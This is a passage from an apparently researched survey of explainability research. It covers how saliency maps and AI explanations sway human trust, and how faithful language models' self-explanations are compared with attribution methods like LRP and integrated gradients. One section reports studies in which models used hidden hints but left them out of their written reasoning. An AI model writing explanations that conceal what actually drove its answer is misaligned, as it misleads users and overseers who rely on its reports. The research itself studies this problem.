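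Pafla and colleagues connect these results through what they call the dilemma of AI errors. A good explanation helps people accept the AI's answer when it is right, but may also persuade them to accept it when it is wrong. On this reading, integrated gradients did well because its maps were unconvincing. Participants rated them lowest, so perhaps they read the passage more carefully, which would fit the extra time they took.

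The correlation with trust is weak support for the dilemma, because participants rated their trust after the last question. By then, those who had caught all four errors had seen the AI be wrong half the time. Nobody told participants the correct answers, so as far as those who had caught none knew, the AI was always right. They would naturally trust it more, which would produce a negative correlation even if the explanations had influenced no one.

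The number of errors also matters. Suppose a trusting reader accepts 95% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones, while a sceptic accepts 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones.

| Share of answers that are right | Trusting reader judges correctly | Sceptic judges correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, as in the experiment | 72.5% | 80% |
| 90% | 90.5% | 80% |

Scepticism helps users when half the answers are wrong, but it does more harm than good when only one in ten is. The researchers say that the 50% error rate may contribute to the correlation between distrust and better performance. The correlation is therefore not a reason to expect distrustful users to do better with a system that is usually right.

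The researchers decided which explanations people saw, so comparing the groups avoids the problem of what caused what. The results were mixed. People shown human highlights found them much more helpful than people shown integrated gradients found theirs, but made fewer correct judgements, as the dilemma predicts. Yet people who saw only the answer highlighted did just as badly, although they saw no argument that could persuade them. People given human text did better than those given no text. Participants trusted the extracts significantly more than ChatGPT's explanations, but each group made 81 correct judgements.

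A direct test would vary the quality of the explanation separately from the answer, so that some readers see a convincing explanation for a wrong answer and others see a poor explanation. Pafla and colleagues always matched the explanation to the answer, and they recommend varying the two separately in future work.

### Explanation confirmation bias

The researchers suggest that readers judge a map by whether it highlights the words they would have highlighted themselves. They call this explanation confirmation bias, and they noticed it in themselves while preparing the study. They were pleased with maps that marked the words they expected and disappointed with the others, although neither reaction had anything to do with which words BERT had used.

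The evidence from participants is indirect. They rated human highlights higher in quality than integrated gradients, but only when the answer was right. The researchers infer that people who read a right answer largely agree on which words support it, and that human highlights match those words. That is plausible, but human highlights were also less scattered, and people may prefer maps that are easy to read. One could separate these two explanations by asking participants to mark the important words first, then showing them equally tidy maps that agree with their choices to different degrees.

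Researchers have described a related effect in medicine. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), a paper on pathologists working with AI, cites a study by Rosenbacke in which medical professionals estimated the risk of repeated ear infections with an AI's help. Rosenbacke uses the term "false confirmation" for cases where wrong AI advice strengthened a person's mistaken judgement. The advice in those cases matched the person's conclusion, whereas in explanation confirmation bias the map matches their reasons, which could make a wrong conclusion even harder to give up. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) similarly warns that people may be more likely to accept explanations written by language models when these fit their existing beliefs.

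If the bias is real, helpfulness ratings reflect a map's plausibility more than its faithfulness, so they are a poor basis for choosing between integrated gradients and LRP.

### Later experiments with wrong answers

Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment directly. Several later studies tested whether explanations make people accept wrong answers. Two of them give much better evidence on this than the correlation with trust does, but neither used attribution maps.

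In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) prompted language models to mark the key facts in a question and the places in their answer that use them. Sixty-three students then judged ten answers each, with up to two minutes per answer. Some saw the marks as coloured highlights, while others saw the same text without them. Only the colours differed, so this comparison does not confuse BERT's mistakes with people's mistakes.

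*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment with 308 people on difficult yes-or-no and either-or questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Each participant saw eight answers from a fictional AI, half of them wrong. The researchers varied whether an answer came with a written explanation and whether it came with links to sources. The table shows how often people reached the correct judgement or answer.

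| What the researchers added | AI right: without | AI right: with | AI wrong: without | AI wrong: with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highlights (Nguyen and colleagues) | 78.8% | 84.5% | 72.2% | 54.8% |
| Written explanation (Kim and colleagues) | 67.2% | 78.2% | 21.8% | 17.2% |
| Links to sources (Kim and colleagues) | 67.2% | 73.4% | 21.8% | 31.8% |

The first two rows show the pattern that Pafla and colleagues proposed, in which highlights and explanations made people more likely to accept an answer, whether or not it was right. The highlights also cut the average time per answer from 62 to 47 seconds, though times varied widely between students. Students may therefore have checked the answers less.

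Whether this does harm overall depends on how often the AI is wrong. In the figures from Nguyen and colleagues, highlights raise people's accuracy by 5.7 points when the AI is right and lower it by 17.4 points when it is wrong, so they improve judgement overall only if the AI is right more than about 75% of the time. If it were right 90% of the time, people would judge 81.5% of answers correctly with highlights and 78.2% without. Explanations can therefore increase overreliance and still improve decisions overall. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, half the answers were wrong, but explanations still raised overall accuracy slightly, from 44.5% to 47.7%, because they helped more with right answers than they hurt with wrong ones.

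Links to sources helped in both cases, although people clicked on them in only about a quarter of the tasks. Unlike an explanation, a source can contradict the answer. Some explanations, however, contradicted themselves. One claimed that over two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at 213 million out of 430 million. People relied less on wrong answers with such contradictions than on wrong answers with no explanation. This is the helpful side of the dilemma, where a bad explanation helps people notice a bad answer. But the contradictions occurred naturally in three of the twelve questions, so something else about those questions may also have reduced reliance.

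Highlights don't always have the effect that Nguyen and colleagues found. In the experiment reported in *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and lay people made tutoring decisions with suggestions from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, written reasoning made people significantly more likely to follow it, while highlighting within the text had no notable effect. When people saw both, lay participants went wrong in 84% of these cases and tutors in 72%. Nguyen and colleagues' highlights connected each step of an answer to a fact in the question, so they may have worked more like an argument than ordinary highlighting does.

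Other researchers have also linked trust to missed errors. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people who agreed with a model and trusted it more were worse at detecting flaws planted in its reasoning. As with the correlation of −0.38, people may have trusted the model more because they missed the flaws, rather than the other way round.

Pafla and colleagues concluded from their results that designers should not call saliency maps explanations. They suggest offering the maps to help readers navigate a text, which might be more useful in long documents than in 150-word passages, and encouraging users to check the AI's answers themselves. Pafla (2026), in *Public Explanations in Human-AI Interaction*, argues more broadly that many so-called explanations are misnamed, which distorts their purpose and can increase overreliance. In his view, an explanation works mainly by drawing attention to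 what matters so that people can question it and act on it, rather than by revealing a model's internal reasoning. He has proposed an experiment to compare explanations of this kind with others.

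## Language models' own explanations against attributions and human highlights, 2023 to 2026

In the reading experiment, ChatGPT wrote reasons for BERT's answers without access to BERT's calculations. Researchers can also ask a language model to explain its own answer, which is called a self-explanation. This takes one extra prompt and no gradients, so it works even with commercial models whose internal values are secret. The same weights produce the answer and the explanation, but the explanation may not accurately describe how the model reached the answer. Many researchers have tested this by asking models to mark words in the input, because they can compare the marks directly with attribution maps and with rationales from people.

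### Asking a model for the words behind its answer

In *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?*, Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT to score every word of a film review from −1 to 1. For "Offers that rare combination of entertainment and education", it gave 0.75 to "entertainment" and "education", 0.5 to "Offers" and "rare", and 0 to the rest. These scores resemble an attribution map, but they add up to 2.5, while ChatGPT stated a confidence of 1. The scores also depended on the order in which the prompt asked for scores and verdict. In a review that praised a film's portrait of "a conflicted soldier", "conflicted" got −0.5 when ChatGPT scored the words before giving its verdict, and 0.8 when it gave the verdict first.

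Other researchers ask the model only for words or phrases. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models*, Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2024) asked the model for the most important phrase behind its assessment, or for several phrases if people had marked several.

*Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (2024) objects that asking a model to explain its answer starts another run of the model, and nothing ties the new text to the process that produced the first answer. An attribution map at least comes from the calculation behind the answer. In *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) point out that a model with the same weights could in principle simulate its own earlier behaviour. They add that it might not need to, because if a model both answers and explains as people do, its explanations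 will match its behaviour without any insight into itself.

### Measuring agreement and faithfulness

The usual measure of agreement with people is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of words on which two markings agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose a person and a model each mark four words in a 20-word sentence and have two in common. They agree on those two and on the 14 words that neither marked, so p_o is 0.8. If both marked four words at random, they would agree on average on 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68 of the words, so p_e is 0.68. Kappa is therefore 0.12/0.32, or about 0.38. With three words in common it would be 0.69.

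Some researchers instead use F1, which combines the share of words marked by the model that the person also marked with the share of words marked by the person that the model also marked. F1 is 0.5 in the example. But a model that marks words at random can also reach 0.5 if it and the person each mark half the text, while its kappa would be zero.

Researchers measure faithfulness with a deletion test on the marked words, recording how often the answer changes (the flip rate) or how far its probability falls. Madsen and colleagues ask for the second answer in a new session, so the earlier conversation can't influence it, and they allow the answer "unknown". A model could pass their test by masking the entire text, which would tell the reader nothing, but they did not see this happen.

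*From Plausible to Actionable* argues that tests based on removing words do not suit self-explanations, and warns that asking for an explanation may change the model's decision. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, for example, ChatGPT classified 92% of the reviews correctly when it gave only a verdict, 88% when it scored the words afterwards and 85% when it scored them first. A self-explanation may therefore come from a slightly different classifier than the one people use when they don't ask for explanations.

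### Why the early comparisons disagreed

Huang and colleagues compared ChatGPT's own scores for the importance of words in 100 review sentences with scores from LIME and occlusion. They used these two methods, which work by removing words, because they couldn't compute gradients for ChatGPT. No method was best on all five of their measures. When ChatGPT gave its verdict before its explanation, for example, comprehensiveness was 0.27 for both the self-explanations and LIME, and 0.20 for occlusion. Yet the methods disagreed strongly about which words mattered.

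Similar scores don't show that the methods were equally good. The researchers had to treat the confidence figure ChatGPT typed as the model's output, and removing a single word rarely changed that figure. They acknowledge that their tests may have been unable to distinguish good explanations from bad ones. The difference in speed was much clearer, since LIME needed an average of 183 extra queries and about 20 minutes per sentence, while ChatGPT gave its own explanation along with the answer.

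Madsen and colleagues found that the most faithful form of self-explanation varied by model. For film reviews, it was an edited review for Llama 2, a list of important words for Mistral and a review with words blanked out for Falcon 40B. The results also varied by task, and the researchers concluded that people should not trust self-explanations in general.

In *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*, Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024) suspect that such mixed results come partly from models that can't do the task. On e-SNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, some models gave the same answer to more than 80% of the questions. Masking the whole input changed fewer than 2% of the answers from Mistral and Llama 2, so no choice of words could have looked important. Leaving out wrongly answered questions, as Madsen and colleagues did, doesn't solve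 this, because a model that always gives the same answer is sometimes right. But a bias towards one answer is a less likely explanation for the result with ChatGPT, which was right at least 80% of the time.

Fayyaz and colleagues therefore repeated the test after fine-tuning the models on each task. The table gives flip rates for e-SNLI after fine-tuning and for MedicalBios before it. MedicalBios contains short biographies of medical workers, and the models could identify the workers' professions with 83% to 90% accuracy before fine-tuning.

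| Words masked | e-SNLI: Mistral | e-SNLI: Llama 2 | e-SNLI: Llama 3 | MedicalBios: Mistral | MedicalBios: Llama 2 | MedicalBios: Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-explanation | 16.3% | 33.0% | 22.3% | 19.3% | 20.6% | 36.9% |
| Gradient × input | 41.3% | 46.0% | 46.0% | 28.4% | 37.4% | 28.8% |
| Human rationale | 50.0% | 50.0% | 51.0% | 44.0% | 50.5% | 40.5% |
| Random words | 27.0% | 26.7% | 28.3% | 5.5% | 15.9% | 4.5% |

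After fine-tuning, the best attribution method beat self-explanations for every model on all three data sets. On e-SNLI, self-explanations from Mistral and Llama 3 did worse than random words. Self-explanations that carry no information about how the model reached its answer should do about as well as random words, so something else probably lowered these scores. Fayyaz and colleagues note that models sometimes returned the wrong number of words or words that weren't in the text, which would make the test mask fewer words.

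Fine-tuning on labels may also have damaged the models' ability to explain. On e-SNLI, Llama 3's self-explanations fell from 43% to 30% in F1 agreement with people, while gradient × input rose from 45% to 49%. The MedicalBios results don't have this problem, but they cover only about 100 biographies. There, Llama 3's self-explanations beat gradient × input by 8 points, while gradient × input scored higher for the other two models. The study also covered attention weights and plain gradients, but not integrated gradients or LRP.

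In every column, the words people had marked changed the most answers. This matters for self-explanations because Randl and colleagues conclude that they are faithful because they imitate human judgement, rather than because the model has access to its own workings. They tested three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters on food recall titles and film review extracts. Gradient and attention methods were no more faithful overall than self-explanations. For the film extracts, the self-explanations matched human marks to varying degrees but did not correlate with the gradient and attention scores.

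This account fits Lu and Ma's finding that GPT-4's guesses about which words mattered to another model did better on a deletion test than integrated gradients. Researchers could test the account by asking a second model to mark the words behind the first model's answer. If deleting those words changed the answer as often as deleting the words the first model marked, the first model's explanation would give no evidence of self-knowledge.

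### Four open models and three tasks

Randl and colleagues left out relevance propagation because they knew of no version that could handle a transformer's skip connections well enough. Brandl and Eberle (2024), in *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, included it. The latest version of their paper covers Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and Mistral, with 7 to 12 billion parameters each, on three tasks:

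- Film reviews. One set has 263 English sentences, which about eight people each had marked. Another has 250 sentences in English, Danish and Italian, with two annotators per language.
- News articles about forced labour. The model decides whether an article contains evidence of a particular warning sign, such as excessive overtime.
- Climate claims. Each of about 100 claims comes with five statements from Wikipedia, and three people marked the words that support or contradict the claim.

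The researchers asked for rationales on the reviews and articles only after the model answered correctly, and they compared rationales on the climate claims only for statements the model had classified correctly. The table gives the range across the four models. Its accuracy column shows macro F1, the average of a model's scores on each possible label.

| Task | Accuracy | Kappa with people |
|---|---|---|
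| Film reviews | 0.84–1.00 | mostly 0.4–0.6 |
| Forced labour: abuse of vulnerability | 0.25–0.57 | 0.12–0.17 |
| Forced labour: abusive conditions | 0.37–0.60 | 0.19–0.27 |
| Forced labour: excessive overtime | 0.60–0.79 | 0.21–0.48 |
| Forced labour: physical and sexual violence | 0.65–0.76 | 0.27–0.41 |
| Climate claims: judging the statements | 0.40–0.54 | 0.12–0.24 |

The exceptions among the film reviews were Mistral in Danish and Italian and Gemma 3 in Danish, with values between 0.31 and 0.33. Brandl and Eberle add that the models had probably seen the English reviews in training, perhaps with rationales, so some of the agreement on those reviews may come from memorization.

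The reviews average 21 tokens and the articles 945, but length can't be the only reason for the differences, because agreement also varied widely between warning signs within the same collection of articles. Overtime and violence have clear keywords such as "hours" and "sexual", whereas an article may only imply that someone abused a worker's vulnerability.

The low values for the climate claims look less like a failure because the three annotators' agreement with one another averaged only 0.36. Gemma 3 scored 0.24, two thirds of the annotators' average. The comparison is rough because Brandl and Eberle compared the models with the annotators' combined marks, but no method can agree closely with people who disagree with one another. One claim, that the polar bear population has been growing, names neither a period nor a place, so readers could reasonably differ about which statements bear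 on it.

To test faithfulness, Brandl and Eberle used the film reviews and two of the warning signs, abuse of vulnerability and violence. They masked words step by step and measured the difference in probability between the correct answer and the alternative. This difference fell most steeply when they masked the words in the self-explanations, especially over the first 5% to 10% of the tokens. Overall, self-explanations were at least as faithful as human rationales. LRP consistently did better than gradient × input, but was weaker than self-explanations on the first few words. In the long articles, the difference sometimes fell and then recovered as more words were masked, perhaps because removing one phrase changes the meaning of the remaining evidence.

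### Who put the words in order

This test removes words in order, but a rationale is a set of words without a ranking. Brandl and Eberle therefore ordered the human and model rationales greedily. At each step they chose the tokens whose removal lowered the probability difference most, one at a time for reviews and three at a time for articles. The rationales were thus ordered by the same quantity that the test measures, while LRP had to use its own ranking.

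Greedy ordering can make even a useless rationale look good. Suppose a text has 200 words and ten of them strongly affect the answer. A word chosen at random has a 5% chance of being one of the ten. A random set of ten words has a 41% chance of containing at least one, and greedy ordering puts that word first. The advantage grows with the size of the set, so it could affect the comparison between models and people if one marked more words than the other.

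Brandl and Eberle also removed the models' words in random order. The effect was weaker and the sharp early fall disappeared, which means much of the early lead depended on the ordering. Random order isn't a fair comparison either, because LRP ranks the words. The researchers favoured LRP in one choice, using conservative LRP's attention rule for Mistral because it gave better faithfulness. For the other models, they used a halving rule like AttnLRP's.

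### Relevance on formatting tokens

A language model's prompt contains the text under study, along with instructions and special tokens, such as a marker for the start of the input. LRP assigns relevance to all of these, and Brandl and Eberle report that the start marker was often among the most relevant tokens. For the forced-labour articles, formatting tokens made up 6% to 33% of LRP's top 5% of tokens, compared with about 1% to 3% for people and models. LRP's top tokens also included "Reuters", "Copyright" and pieces of web addresses.

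The figure was between 6% and 7% for Gemma 3, about 17% for Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3, and between 32% and 33% for Mistral. Formatting tokens make up about 12% of the articles. If both counts use the same definition, these tokens were under-represented at the top of LRP's ranking for Gemma 3 and heavily over-represented for Mistral. Mistral was also the only model with the different attention rule, so either the model or the rule could be responsible for its high figure.

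LRP isn't necessarily wrong to assign relevance to a start marker. Brandl and Eberle point out that the model needs such tokens for its internal processing, so LRP may correctly describe a part of the calculation unrelated to forced labour. But people and models were asked for evidence in the text, which rules out the start marker. Each formatting token near the top of LRP's ranking takes a place that a self-explanation fills with a word of evidence, so LRP can score lower than self-explanations even if it ranks the article's words well.

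A fair test would let every method choose from the same words, excluding the prompt and special tokens, and would remove the same number of words each time. It would also order the words consistently, either by having the model and LRP each rank their own or by applying greedy ordering to equally large sets from the model, people and LRP. Applying greedy ordering to a random set of the same size would show how much of the score comes from the ordering.

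LRP should also explain the difference between the two answers' scores, because the test measures a difference. Any contribution that the start marker makes equally to both answers would then cancel, as that of "France" did when "Paris" was compared with "Lyon". Finally, people and models often mark whole phrases, while LRP's top tokens are scattered. Removing a phrase can destroy evidence that survives the loss of one word, so the test should add up LRP's relevance over phrases too.

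Without these controls, Brandl and Eberle's result shows that self-explanations contain words that strongly affect the answer, but not that a model picks those words better than LRP does.

### Asking the model to change its own answer

A model can also explain its answer by editing the input so that the answer changes, rather than by marking words. Madsen and colleagues give the example of Llama 2 rejecting a candidate for a senior software job. When they asked for a small edit that would reverse the decision, the model changed a degree in biology to one in computer science. In a new session, it accepted the edited CV. Checking the explanation this way is simple and doesn't require masked text.

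Randl and colleagues found that how often the models' edits changed the answer depended heavily on the task. About 95% of the two larger models' edits did so on film reviews, but the best model's rate on food recalls was only 41%. The failed edits often targeted the right word but didn't change it usefully. Llama 3 replaced "salmonella" with "e. coli", which belongs to the same class of hazard, and the Gemma models put the word in bold instead of replacing it. The researchers therefore suggest naming the target class in the prompt.

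In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) tested ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, ranging from 1 billion to over 70 billion parameters. Larger models did much better. Flip rate correlated with model size at 0.87 and rose 12 percentage points with each doubling in size. A larger share of the bigger models' edits also fell on words that people had marked as evidence.

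When the researchers told the models to identify the key evidence before editing, the edits became smaller and agreed better with human rationales, but changed the answer less often. The models and texts were the same in both conditions, so this is good evidence that a prompt can make an explanation more plausible and less faithful.

A successful edit shows that the change was enough to alter the answer, but not that the model knew why it had answered as it did. Anyone can guess that changing "excellent" to "terrible" will turn a positive review into a negative one. Larger models may just be better at writing convincing opposites, so here too the comparison needs edits written by someone other than the model.

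### What a sentence can state and what it can leave out

A model's free-text explanation, like the reasons people wrote in the reading experiment, can state things that highlighted words can't. For the polar bear claim, a model could write that a count from one decade doesn't settle it because the claim gives no dates. Such an explanation is harder to check than a highlight, because researchers can't mask a written reason and run the model again as they can with a highlighted word.

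*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) proposes testing explanations by their counterfactual simulatability, which measures whether an explanation lets people predict the model's answers to related inputs. Suppose a model labels a food recall "biological" and explains that the notice mentions bacteria. Readers will expect the same label for another notice that mentions bacteria. If the model labels that one "chemical", the explanation was misleading, even if it sounded sensible. Colin and colleagues tested attribution maps in a similar way, using images of huskies and foxes.

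Other experiments ask a model the same question with and without a hint, such as a remark that favours one option. If the hint changes the answer, it was a cause, and a faithful explanation should mention it. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) summarises the main results. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues showed that models often used hidden cues but left them out of the reasoning they wrote. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues tested state-of-the-art reasoning models of the time, which write out long chains of steps before answering. These models seldom mentioned the hints, even when the hints had clearly influenced their answers.

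These experiments are stronger evidence than the masking tests because the researchers know a cause of the answer in advance, as Bastings and colleagues did with their planted tokens. An explanation that leaves out the hint can still be partly true, but the reader sees a complete argument with no sign that its conclusion depended on the hint.

A model may also detect an influence without reporting it. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes fine-tuned models that correctly identified influential factors but struggled to state them, even when explicitly prompted for an explanation. It warns that more capable models may write more plausible explanations without becoming more faithful. This is consistent with the gains with model size that Kalyvas and colleagues measured, because rewriting a review is a different task from disclosing a hint.

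Attribution maps may have an advantage here because a hint consists of tokens in the prompt, which a map can highlight even if the model doesn't mention them. That advantage depends on the method, since integrated gradients missed many of the planted tokens in BERT. One could measure it by testing both kinds of explanation on the same hints and counting how often the map ranks the hint near the top and how often the model's written explanation mentions it.

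*Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that the right balance between the two properties depends on the application. A student may benefit from a clear argument for a correct answer even if the model reached it differently. Someone checking a hiring model for bias needs to know what changed its decisions, which a plausible argument could hide.

### Turning attribution maps into sentences

A verbalised map puts attributions into words and is meant to combine the two forms of explanation. *Saliency Map Verbalization*, a 2023 paper, compares methods that need no language model with methods that instruct one to write the text, a difference that matters for faithfulness. If a map for "something the true film buff will enjoy" gives "enjoy" the highest attribution, a fixed template could produce "The word 'enjoy' contributed most to the label 'positive'." This sentence is as accurate as the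 map and easier to read, but it doesn't explain why the word contributed.

A language model given the same map might write that the reviewer recommends the film to enthusiasts. That is a better explanation of the review, but the reason isn't in the map, and the model may have taken it from the sentence itself. A simple control is to give the model a map with shuffled attributions. If it produces the same explanation, the explanation doesn't depend on the map.

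Even a template that puts attributions into words can overstate what they show. For example, "Without the word 'enjoy', the review would be negative" describes the effect of removing the word, which an attribution alone doesn't establish. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) compares verbalised attributions with the reasons that models generate themselves.

Attributions can also be used to train models to explain themselves. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) uses an attribution method to find the most influential word in an input. It then builds a one-word explanation by naming that word, blanking it out or replacing it, and trains the model to give explanations in these three styles. The paper calls these explanations pseudo-faithful, because fully faithful ones are not available to train on.

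The trained explanations can inherit the faults of the attribution method, and a single word can't represent a joint effect like that in min(x₁, x₂). The model might also learn only that words like "hate" are usually a safe choice, rather than learning to report what influenced its answer. To test this, one could plant a new shortcut in the model after the explanation training and check whether its explanations start to name the planted word.
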